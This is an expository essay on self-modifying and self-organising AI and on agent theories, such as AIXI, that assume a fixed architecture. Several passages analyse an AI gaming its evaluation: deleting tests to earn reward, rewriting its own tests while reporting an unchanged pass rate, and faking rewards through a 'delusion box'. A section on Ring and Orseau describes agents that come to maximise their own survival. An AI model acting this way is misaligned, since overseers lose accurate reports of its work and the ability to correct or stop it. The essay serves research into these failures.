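# Self-modifying and self-organising AI systems and the limits of theories that assume a fixed architecture

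## What changes and what stays fixed

A self-modifying AI system changes its own program, goal, model class, weights or approval rule while it operates. A self-organising system changes its structure through local interactions among its parts, and no component plans or approves the result. Engineers now build both kinds, but most formal theories of rational agents and of learning describe neither, because they assume a fixed architecture. In a fixed architecture, the designer chooses the parts and their connections before the system runs, and nothing changes them afterwards.

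A system with a fixed architecture can still change a great deal. A chess program can go from making random moves to beating every human alive by adjusting numbers within a structure that stays the same. So whether a theorem still applies to a system that changes depends on which part changed and what changed it.

### The agent and its environment

Theories of agents usually start with a loop. At each step the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever reaches the agent in reply, such as a camera image, a line of text or an error message. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines the loop with finite sets of actions and percepts. The history is the full sequence so far, *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂ and so on. For a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files, the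 actions are the commands, the percepts are what the terminal prints back, and the history is the complete log of the session.

A policy maps each possible history to the next action, π(*h*) = *a*. Its input is the whole history, not just the latest observation. In this framework, an agent is defined entirely by its policy, so two programs that would act identically on every possible history count as the same policy, even if their code differs.

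The utility function defines the goal by scoring histories. In Everitt and colleagues' version, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted total, *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.9, a point of utility ten steps further off counts for about a third as much, and no history can score more than 10. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept contains a reward and the utility function returns the latest reward. A reward for passing tests is the same whether the coding agent fixed the bug or deleted the test, but a general utility function can score the two cases differently because a history also records what the agent did.

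The agent also needs a belief, which gives the probability of each next percept after any history and action. A rational agent in this sense picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own belief and utility function. Many textbooks simplify further by using a Markov decision process, which lists the world's possible states in advance and assumes that the current state includes everything relevant about the past.

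Learning theory starts with a learner that receives labelled examples and must output a rule for labelling new ones. The hypothesis class is the set of rules it can output. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a small example in which the learner labels points on a line between −1 and 1 as plus or minus by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree one can change sign only once along the line, so it cannot label −0.8 minus, 0 plus and 0.8 minus. A polynomial of degree two can, and 0.25 − *x*² is one that does. More data would not help a learner limited to degree one, because no rule in its class gives those labels. The classical guarantees compare a learner with the best rule in its class, so they are meaningful only if the class is specified.

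All of this rests on a separation between agent and environment. In the standard loop, the agent's actions affect only the environment, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is the purest case. A program that can write to its own directory breaks this separation, and so, in a cruder way, does a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Everitt and colleagues count the crash as self-modification, whether or not it was intended, because it changes how the rover will act from then on.

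### One coding agent, three kinds of change

If the coding agent improves over a month, the improvement may come from changes to its model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, retrains the model behind its Composer agent on signals from real users, and its pipeline produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. Even at that speed, this is learning in the ordinary sense, because engineers design the training procedure and the agent cannot change it.

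An agent may also have rewritten its own code. The code, tools, prompts and tests around a trained model make up its scaffold, which is ordinary software of the kind coding agents are good at editing. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one Python program contains both the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes, and the agent can edit either. The agent starts with little more than a command line, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the code base. In some runs it added a persistent memory and a tracker for its own scores. The underlying model's weights stayed frozen throughout.

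That agent could rewrite its procedure for *proposing* changes. The main experiments kept the evaluator, the task data and the rule for choosing which versions get to produce successors outside the editable program, partly to stop the agent from gaming its own evaluation. (A preliminary experiment did make the selection rule editable.) An agent that could also rewrite the test its changes must pass would be different and more worrying, and descriptions of "self-improving" systems often blur the two. Even a much weaker system may be called self-improving. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes prompt improvers that change the prompt, while their own code, written by human researchers, stays fixed as the agent learns.

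The remaining possibility is that nobody edited anything and the structure came from many agents working at once. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude sharing one code base with no agent in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file. If two claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose again. These collisions, rather than a plan, determined which agent worked on what at any given time.

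Self-organisation is the usual word for this, though it is hard to pin down. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, declines to define it but says we can describe a system as self-organising when its elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. He contrasts this with central control, where a few elements direct the rest, and with distributed work, where a problem splits into parts that can be handled independently. Carlini's project shifted between these categories. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could take a different one, which is close to distributed work. Compiling the Linux kernel was one big task, and the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this from outside by redesigning the test harness. He had also assigned several agents their jobs by hand, such as merging duplicate code or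 writing documentation.

Mixtures like this seem to be normal. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that Cursor first gave its agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for locks, and even with a better locking scheme they kept to small, safe edits. Cursor then assigned separate roles for planning and carrying out tasks, which solved most of the coordination trouble. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports results more favourable to self-organisation, in experiments with up to 256 agents, but its best arrangement was also a hybrid. Agents spoke in a fixed order, and each chose its own role after reading what the earlier ones had produced. With capable models, this beat a central coordinator by about 14 per cent on quality, as judged by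 another language model, and eight agents produced 5,006 different roles over the runs. With a weaker model, free choice of roles did worse than assigned roles. So "self-organising" better describes a particular feature of a system (here the roles, but not the speaking order) than the whole system.

Gershenson treats self-organisation as a way of describing a system rather than a property it has. He cites W. Ross Ashby, who coined the term in 1947, for the point that almost any system qualifies if one is free to call its resting state "organised". That may be too loose for engineering, where it matters whether a system rewrites its code or its structure emerges from interactions. A rewrite leaves an edit that someone can read, test and refuse, but when sixteen agents gradually divide up their work, the change is spread across many small, unremarkable choices and there is no such edit to review.

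### Why learning is not self-modification

Learning and self-modification seem hard to distinguish. A system that learns behaves differently on Friday than it did on Monday, so it has arguably changed its policy.

In the formal sense it has not. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates how good each action is in each state. After every step it moves the entry for the action it took towards the observed result, and in the simplest case it then takes the action with the highest entry. Say our coding agent can fix a certain kind of bug by either patching the line or rewriting the function. Both entries start at 0.5, each update moves an entry halfway towards the reward just received, and ties go to patching. For simplicity, we ignore later rewards. The agent patches first. If the reward is 1, the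 entry for patching rises to 0.75 and the agent patches again. If the reward is 0, the entry falls to 0.25 and the agent rewrites the function next time.

The same behaviour can be written as a rule over histories. The agent patches if its log is empty or records "patched, reward 1", and rewrites if the log records "patched, reward 0". One could extend this rule to logs of any length before the agent takes its first step, and nothing that happened later would change it. The policy, which maps histories to actions, is therefore fixed even though the map from states to actions changes.

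Self-modification enters when an action has a second effect. In the model that Everitt and colleagues propose, each action does something to the world and also selects the policy that will choose the next action. Suppose the coding agent opens the file with its own update rule and changes the step size from one half to zero. Its table is now frozen. Hand the *original* program the same log, edit included, and it would go on adjusting its entries, so sooner or later the two disagree about what to do next. A Q-learner never fails this check: the original program, given the log, always does exactly what the running system does. (The check does depend on what one counts as the original program. If it includes the interpreter that reads whatever is in the file, the answer is less clear.)

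Rewriting code is neither necessary nor sufficient for changing behaviour. Q-learning changes behaviour without changing the program. Just-in-time compilation, a long-established use of self-modifying code, rewrites a program's instructions as it runs to make it faster, but is supposed to leave what the program computes unchanged. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility, could in principle make either kind of change.

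Authors disagree about where ordinary learning ends and self-modification begins, though the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that switches from one optimisation method to another once some condition holds. They agree that this is still a single map from histories to updates, and therefore ordinary online learning, but they class it as a mild case of self-modification. They include it because a learner that picks its own update rule on limited evidence can overfit that choice, just as it can overfit anything else, and describing the whole procedure as a single function does not prevent this.

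### A vocabulary for the parts

Wang and colleagues divide a learner into five components, or axes, that can change. The algorithmic axis is the update rule, including its schedules and stopping conditions. The representational axis is the hypothesis class. The architectural axis is the wiring, which includes how information passes between parts, how many layers there are and where the memory sits. The substrate axis is the underlying machine, including its storage capacity. The metacognitive axis is the scheduler or filter that decides which edits to try and which to accept. The part that decides which edits to accept can be called the approval rule. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) treat it as an automated check that must halt and return yes or no.

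All five kinds of change can occur in a coding agent. It might replace one-shot answers with a loop that writes, tests and repairs code (algorithmic), or add a store of code templates (representational). It might also put a separate verifier after the planner, move to a different execution sandbox, or revise its rule about which edits are worth trying.

The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. Tuning a learning rate usually leaves the hypothesis class unchanged, while tuning a network's depth changes it, and the same search script may do both. Wang and colleagues state that architecture matters to their theory only through the set of functions it makes available. They keep it as a separate axis because architecture is what engineers change directly.

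Wang and colleagues let the learner change along any of the five axes, one at a time, but keep its goal fixed, with a given utility function driving the choices. Everitt and colleagues do roughly the reverse. They let the policy or the utility function change, and assume that no self-modification disturbs the agent's belief about the world. So theories written for self-modifying systems also hold something fixed. Zhang and colleagues remark that every implemented system has some fixed boundary too, such as the hardware, the execution environment or the objective, and they present their own work as moving that boundary outward, not as removing it.

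| Part of the agent | Theory that holds it fixed | What could rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The standard agent and environment loop, including AIXI | A program with access to its own source code, such as a Gödel machine |
| Utility function | Expected utility theory; standard reinforcement learning | A stray command: in an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens |
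| States of the world | Markov decision processes | A learner that replaces its categories with new ones |
| Hypothesis class | Classical learning theory | Added features, templates or retrieval memories |
| Update rule | Most theory of online and continual learning | An agent that edits its own training code |
| Architecture | Classical learning theory | An agent that adds a planner or verifier; interactions among many agents |
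| Computing substrate | Learning theory for general-purpose computers | A move to a machine with strictly limited memory |
| Approval rule | The safety guarantees of Wang and colleagues, which need the gate to stay intact | An agent that can edit its own tests or selection rule |

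## Is a self-rewriting program only data for a fixed machine?

A coding agent that edits its own update rule still runs on an interpreter, the program that reads and executes source code, and the interpreter stays the same when the agent's file changes. Alan Turing's universal machine supports a general objection to the idea of self-modification. The machine has a fixed transition table, a finite list of rules for what to do next given its internal state and the symbol in front of it, and it can run any program written on its tape. A self-rewriting program is then a stretch of tape whose contents change as the machine works, as they can with any program. On this view, every supposedly self-modifying system is a fixed machine with changing data.

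Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every rewrite that a program makes to itself is a computable step.
2. A universal machine with a fixed transition table can carry out any sequence of computable steps and treat the program as data.
3. So every self-modifying program has a fixed architecture one level down.
4. Theorems about fixed architectures apply to any system that has one.
5. So the existing theorems already cover self-modifying systems.

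A fixed machine can run any self-rewriting program, and the classical results on machine models make that claim precise. But a theorem about learning or rational choice assumes that some particular thing stays fixed, such as a hypothesis class or a goal. The machine's fixed transition table does not guarantee this, so it is not enough to make the theorem apply to the program.

### What a fixed program can imitate

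In 1948 engineers at Manchester got a computer to store its program together with its data. According to the University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers*, the first benefit people saw was that a program could alter itself while running. Primitive hardware made this necessary then, but programmers rarely do it now. *Random-Access Stored-Program Machines, an Approach to Programming Languages* (Elgot and Robinson 1964, reprinted 1982) presents an abstract model of such computers as a framework for discussing programming languages.

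Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, compared a machine that can edit its own program with one whose program never changes. Both have an unlimited row of numbered registers, each holding an integer. Suppose register 50 contains 207, and the program needs the contents of register 207. The fixed-program machine has an instruction that looks in register 50 and then goes to the register whose number it finds there. The stored-program machine has no such instruction, so it copies 207 into the address field of one of its own instructions, changing "add register 0" to "add register 207", and then executes the edited instruction. Without edits like this, its program could reach only the registers named when it was written.

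Cook and Reckhow proved that the two machines are equally fast, up to a constant factor, at recognising any set of strings that either can recognise, provided the time bound is at least the length of the input. A fixed program can simulate a self-modifying one by copying it into an array and interpreting it one instruction at a time. Imitating each instruction takes time proportional to the time it originally took. In the other direction, a sequence of at most six stored-program instructions replaces each fixed-program instruction.

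So the objector is right about which functions a machine can compute and nearly right about speed, though constant factors can still matter. Mehlhorn, Paul and Uhrig (1992), in *k versus k+1 Index Registers and Modifiable versus Non-modifiable Programs*, proved that a self-modifying program is strictly faster at copying a block of *N* words to one or more other places in memory whose addresses become known only when the program starts. For a single copy, any program must load each word once and store it once, so it needs at least 2*N* steps.

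A self-modifying program can write the two addresses into its own instructions at the start and then run at almost exactly that speed, with an overhead per word that shrinks towards zero as its main loop gets longer. A fixed program on a machine with four registers, only one of which can hold an address for memory access, needs at least one extra step for every 128 words on large enough problems. The gap is small, and one more address register closes it. The proof also assumes that loading a word affects the processor in a very limited way, and Mehlhorn and colleagues left the general case open. Still, a guarantee that a program will answer within 50 milliseconds may no longer hold when the program runs on an interpreter, even if every answer stays the same.

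### Where rewriting adds power

Reiter (1972), in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, remarks that no form of self-modification can enlarge the class of computable functions. Rewriting its own program therefore adds nothing to what a machine can compute if it can already compute every computable function, but it can make a very large difference for a weaker machine.

A finite automaton, about the weakest machine in common use, reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and has no other memory. It cannot check whether a string consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. With ten states, at least two of the eleven counts of *a*'s from 0 to 10 must leave it in the same state, so it cannot distinguish them when it reads the *b*'s.

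In *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Shutt (1993) let an automaton add states and transitions as it reads. Their machine for this task first creates a state that leads straight to acceptance. Each time it reads an *a*, it creates another state, from which a *b* leads to the state created just before. After *aaa*, it has a chain of three links, each requiring a *b*. It then moves to the head of the chain, and only *bbb* will take it to the end.

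Self-modifying programs get their extra power from being able to grow. Rubinstein and Shutt note that a self-modifying automaton that can only add transitions between its original states can do no more than an ordinary one. Reiter had found much the same for flowcharts that rewrite their own instructions. If the program can take only finitely many forms, a larger, fixed flowchart can do the same work by keeping a separate copy of each instruction for each form. This is no longer possible when the program can grow without limit. In Reiter's example, a program adds another copy of an operation each time a test succeeds, then runs the whole chain when the test fails. No flowchart of his fixed kind can do this, because it would have to count the successes.

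It seems fair to object that the new states are just a form of memory. Rubinstein and Shutt (1995), in a formal follow-up also called *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, proved that these machines accept exactly the languages that Turing machines accept. These are the recursively enumerable languages, meaning the sets of strings whose members some program can eventually confirm. The proof uses chains of transitions as a tape. Even so, someone who analysed the original automaton, with its handful of states, would have been badly wrong about what it could do.

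The same report also shows that if the machine may have infinitely many different rewriting actions, and the rewriting rule need not be computable, it can accept any language, including languages that no program can recognise. This is possible because the rule can simply contain the answers. The objection therefore needs its first premise, that every rewrite is a computable step. Ordinary software satisfies this premise if all its rewrites come from running code.

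### Guarantees that do not carry over

The coding agent that set its own step size to zero counted as self-modifying because it no longer did what its original program would have done. If we count the interpreter as the original program, that difference disappears, because the interpreter also stops updating the table once the log includes the edit. This description is correct but of little use for working out whether the agent would keep learning, since guarantees for Q-learning apply to a learner that keeps updating its table.

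The same thing happens with a bounded hypothesis class. Recall the learner that can label points on a line only by the sign of a polynomial of degree one. If it can edit its own limit on the degree, the interpreter underneath will run it at any degree it chooses. One can then say that its class was always the set of all polynomials, and that this class never changed. But polynomials of unlimited degree can fit any labelling of any finite set of distinct points, so a perfect fit no longer gives any assurance about new points. The guarantee depended on the small class. (Moving a learner to an equally powerful computer does no such damage, as Wang and colleagues prove.)

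A fixed interpreter does not protect a program's goal either. It runs a chess program that scores wins, and it runs that program just as correctly after a bug has set the utility of every outcome to 1. An objector who wants to apply the old theorem about goals has to show that the utility function does not change, which is the point in dispute.

Even "deterministic" is hard to define for a machine that can change its own transition table. For an ordinary finite automaton, one reads the table and checks that no state has two transitions for the same symbol. Shutt (1995) found in *Self-Modifying Finite Automata* that there are two possible definitions once the table can change. One requires only that the machine never face a choice during a run. The stricter one forbids any state in any table the machine reaches from having two transitions for the same symbol, even if the machine never visits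 that state. The two definitions differ on machines with useless states, and because of the halting problem, no general procedure can identify which states are useless.

Shutt also considered the much stronger requirement that every table the machine could produce be free of choices, even if one could stop it at any moment, put it in any state with any input, and let it go on rewriting itself. A machine that meets this requirement and never deletes transitions can recognise only what an ordinary finite automaton can, so it loses all the power that rewriting had added. A deterministic Turing machine can simulate every one of these automata, including the nondeterministic ones, by trying each branch, so the existence of such a simulation does not guarantee that an automaton's tables are free of choices.

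### Must something always stay fixed?

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) accepts that something always stays fixed and asks what happens when a system's changes reach that part too. On this account, modification is always one part of a system acting on another, so the part making a change must stay fixed at least during that change. It need not be the same part each time. If two programs took turns rewriting each other, both would have changed after two turns, even though one of them stayed fixed during each turn.

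The formal version represents each possible state of the system as a basis vector, and anything that acts on states as an operator, in effect a matrix. The update operator *U* modifies the system. The discrimination operator *D* represents the tests, such as a benchmark suite, that the system uses to tell its features apart. The self-representation operator *R* maps a state to the system's description of itself. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. For *U* and *D*, this means that the commutator, [*U*, *D*] = *UD* − *DU*, is zero.

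Perrier identifies what an update leaves unchanged with its commutant, the set of all operators that commute with it. Every update has a commutant, which contains at least the identity operator and the update itself, so having one does not show that a system has a significant fixed part. Perrier therefore looks within the commutant for a projector, which divides the space of states into two pieces that the update never mixes. If one piece carries a property that makes the system count as the same system, such as its causal history, the projector can serve as a stable criterion of identity.

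The main theorem concerns a self-description built from the tests. Suppose *R* combines *D* with operators from the commutant of *U*, using only sums and products. Then

[*U*, *R*] = *A*₁[*U*, *D*]*B*₁ + *A*₂[*U*, *D*]*B*₂ + …,

where the *A*'s and *B*'s depend on how one built *R*. The proof uses a product rule like the one in calculus: [*U*, *XY*] = [*U*, *X*]*Y* + *X*[*U*, *Y*]. If *R* is *D* applied twice, for instance, then [*U*, *R*] = [*U*, *D*]*D* + *D*[*U*, *D*]. So if updating interferes with the tests, the interference normally spreads to the self-description. An agent may report that it passes 90 per cent of its tests and then rewrite the tests. Its next report may also be 90 per cent, but the two numbers no longer measure the same thing.

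Perrier acknowledges exceptions, because the terms can cancel. Suppose a system has two states, *a* and *b*, and *U* sends both to *a* while *D* swaps them. Swapping and then updating ends in *a*, while updating and then swapping ends in *b*, so the operators do not commute. But swapping twice leaves every state unchanged, and that operation commutes with every update, so there is no interference if *R* is *D* applied twice. Perrier calls such cases structurally exceptional. That is reasonable for operators picked at random, but engineers choose theirs deliberately, and they often work hard to make a reported quantity insensitive to changes elsewhere.

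Perrier uses a non-zero commutator to represent an update that alters the tests, but a commutator can also be non-zero when the tests have not changed. Suppose *D* runs a fixed test suite and writes the score into the system's state, and *U* fixes a bug. The state ends up with the old score if the tests run before the fix, and the new score if they run after it. *U* and *D* therefore do not commute, even though the test suite is the same. Perrier's definitions do not specify what *D* does to a state, so other readings may avoid this problem. Anyone who applies the theorem to real software has to choose a reading and check it.

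One also has to decide where the system ends. Perrier counts the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and is scored on benchmarks, among the designs with a fixed part, because the benchmarks do not change, just as the proof background does not change in the original Gödel machine. Later in the paper, Perrier uses the same agent as an example of a system whose updates may alter its own tests, this time at the level of "policies-under-benchmarks". Both classifications might be defensible at different levels of description, but the theorem does not determine which level matters. It also does not rule out a stable identity for a system that rewrites its tests. A projector that commutes with both *U* and *D* must also commute with [*U*, *D*], but some projectors may still meet that restriction.

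Michael Timothy Bennett's term "computational dualism" compares software and the machine that runs it to a mind and a body. In Perrier's summary, supposedly intelligent software depends on its interpreter. The expression 3/2, for example, gives 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3, so source code has no definite behaviour until one specifies what will run it. A guarantee about a program is therefore a guarantee about the program and its interpreter together. The universal-machine objection assumes that the interpreter stays fixed, but a coding agent with a command line may be able to install a different version of Python, which can change the agent's behaviour even though nobody has edited its code.

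## AIXI and the agent that nothing can alter

A coding agent may be able to replace the interpreter it runs on, and so may anyone else with access to the machine. AIXI's definition gives the environment no way to change the program that chooses its actions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI the best current understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, so leaving out this possibility affects much of the theory built on AIXI.

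The true environment is unknown, so AIXI considers all the computable ones. Each hypothesis is a program *q* that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). The mixture ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ) is the total weight of all programs that print the percepts *e*₁…*e*ₘ when given the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ. The double bar separates the percepts, which the programs predict, from the actions, which they take as input.

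Each percept *e* contains an observation and a reward *r*. At step *k*, if *m* is the last step that counts, AIXI chooses

*a*ₖ = arg max[*a*ₖ] Σ[*e*ₖ] … max[*a*ₘ] Σ[*e*ₘ] (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₘ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₘ)

The brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The formula weights the total reward of every possible future by the mixture, sums over the percepts that might arrive and maximises over the available actions. This alternation of sums and maxima is called expectimax.

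Suppose only two programs still fit the log, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, which normalises to 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the rewards are swapped. With two presses remaining, starting on the left has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, because even a first press that gives 0 reveals which button to use next. Starting on the right has an expected total of 1.2.

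That calculation assumed that the agent would use what it had learned and press the better button the second time. The formula makes this assumption at every later step, since it takes a maximum at each one. The actions are also to the right of the double bar, so no hypothesis can describe what determines them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, with a policy that nothing in the environment overwrites. They compare it to a video game player who only watches the screen and presses buttons.

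*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI can consider the possibility that its actions stop working in those rooms, because that is a fact about the environment, but it cannot consider the possibility that something else will choose its actions. It would therefore keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

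### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but AIXI itself is incomputable. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's predictions. A slightly longer program could then run it and print, at every step, whichever bit the mixture gave the lower probability. This longer program would be one of the hypotheses, so with enough data the mixture would have to learn to predict it. But the mixture gives every bit the program prints a probability of at most one half, so it never learns to do so. Therefore no program can compute the mixture, or AIXI, which plans with it. An environment that AIXI considers may contain a rough imitation of AIXI, but not AIXI itself or, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, another AIXI agent.

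A smaller class of hypotheses does not necessarily help, because the agent usually falls outside that class too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only opponents who cooperate until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the players themselves belong to the class they consider. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Game theorists say a belief has a grain of truth if it gives some probability to what the other players really do. The corresponding assumption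 in learning theory is realizability, which requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses.

AIXI can still predict well without realizability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a Bayesian mixture never does much worse than any hypothesis it contains. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss in bits exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂ 1024 = 10, however long the data run. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions do need realizability, and Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without it.

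### Letting the world write to the agent

One response is to put the agent's code inside the environment. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compared four agents modelled on AIXI that differ in what they maximise. They first gave the agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. They then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program as well.

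| Agent | What it maximises | With a delusion box | When the world can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent that wants only to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations that count as success | May find somewhere safe and then use the box, or pursue the real goal |
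| Prediction-seeking | Correct guesses about its next percept | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Tries to survive, but has to choose between watching for danger and easy predictions |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Does not keep using it | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

The reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If *P* is the probability it assigns to the box existing and *r̄* is the average reward it expects without the box, using the box is worth more than *P*, and ignoring it is worth less than 1 − *P*(1 − *r̄*). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), which is two thirds if it expects an average reward of 0.5. It can still observe the world, because it needs to fake only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have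 to replace their observations too, so they can no longer observe the world.

A simple special case shows the link with survival. Suppose the environment can either leave the agent's program alone or replace it with a simpleton that always sets the box to a reward of 0. The original program always sets it to 1. The agent then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact, so maximising reward is the same as maximising survival. The argument assumes the agent already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" rather than theorems.

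Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the program of an agent that cares only about survival, for one step, whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it would never find out if the danger had passed.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Their argument shows that this agent has no reason to deceive itself, but not that anyone would want its discoveries or its methods of obtaining them. The model is also only half embedded, because the agent's code sits in the environment but runs on an infinitely fast device outside it.

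The same two researchers removed that device a year later. In Orseau and Ring (2012), *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the agent is a set of bits in the world, and the world's own laws do all its computing. The value of such an agent is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ[πₜ] ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × (γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ))

Here π₁ is the string of bits that the programmers put into the world, and πₜ is whatever that part of the world contains at step *t*. The function ρ gives the probability of each next state according to the world's laws, or the best available estimate of them. The utility function is *u*, and γₜ sets how much step *t* counts. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among strings up to a maximum length. Without that limit, the best string might be infinitely long. Actions and percepts do not appear in the formula.

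Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores a point for every step that a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. Stray moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square may have to detect and avoid them. Soon after the start, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

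This model seems to describe a physical machine's situation more faithfully than the others, but it is hard to prove much with it. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on something like a superintelligent designer who stands outside the world and picks the best string to place in it. Orseau and Ring accept that the framework leaves real choice to whoever writes π₁, and that we know far too little about ρ to solve the equation.

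### Joint AIXI

A less drastic change keeps the actions and percepts but makes the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It still plans by expectimax, but it applies the universal mixture to the whole history, so each hypothesis is a program that generates both actions and percepts.

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI uses only the percepts. If the agent has two equally likely hypotheses, and one gave its latest action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1 before the next percept arrives. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory, where agents rate an action by how good it would be to learn that they had taken it.

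Researchers had widely assumed that such an agent would fail to learn, since its actions come from an incomputable process that none of its hypotheses describes. Wyeth and Hutter tested this on about the simplest environment possible, which copies the agent's last action back as the reward, so action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0. Adapting an earlier theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never reliably assigns high probability to the next percept being a copy. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct copies shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because the program "copy the last action" is one of its hypotheses and always predicts correctly.

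The joint mixture has no such hypothesis, because every program in it must also predict the actions. A program that contains the copying rule but cannot predict the actions loses weight each time it gets one wrong. This problem arises only when the action sequence is incomputable, because the mixture can learn any computable sequence.

Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff normalisation corrects this by dividing each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this correction the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment of the class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends.

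It follows that, in the copying environment, the uncorrected mixture assigned probability to there being no next percept, rather than increasingly to the wrong one. If it gives 0.7 to the correct copy, 0.001 to the wrong bit and the rest to the history ending, normalisation raises the 0.7 to more than 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, though the question is open.

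The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce a sequence like the adversary's. If it settled on pressing 1 forever, for instance, the sequence would be computable and the mixture would learn it. So the theorem does not prove that joint AIXI behaves badly, and Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

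### Agents that can predict themselves

Reflective oracles avoid the problem by putting the agent and its hypotheses on the same level. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a machine, an input and a number *p*, and determines whether the machine prints 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The machine may itself consult the oracle, which seems to invite contradiction.

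Leike and colleagues consider a machine that queries an oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to print 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make it print 0, and a definite no would make it print 1, so either answer would be false. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the question, here one half. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, which avoids the contradiction. Random answers also solve the problem of the contrarian program that kept AIXI out of its own hypotheses.

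Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although one never knows how close the current guess is. Because the oracle is allowed to answer at random, it provides too little information to solve the halting problem.

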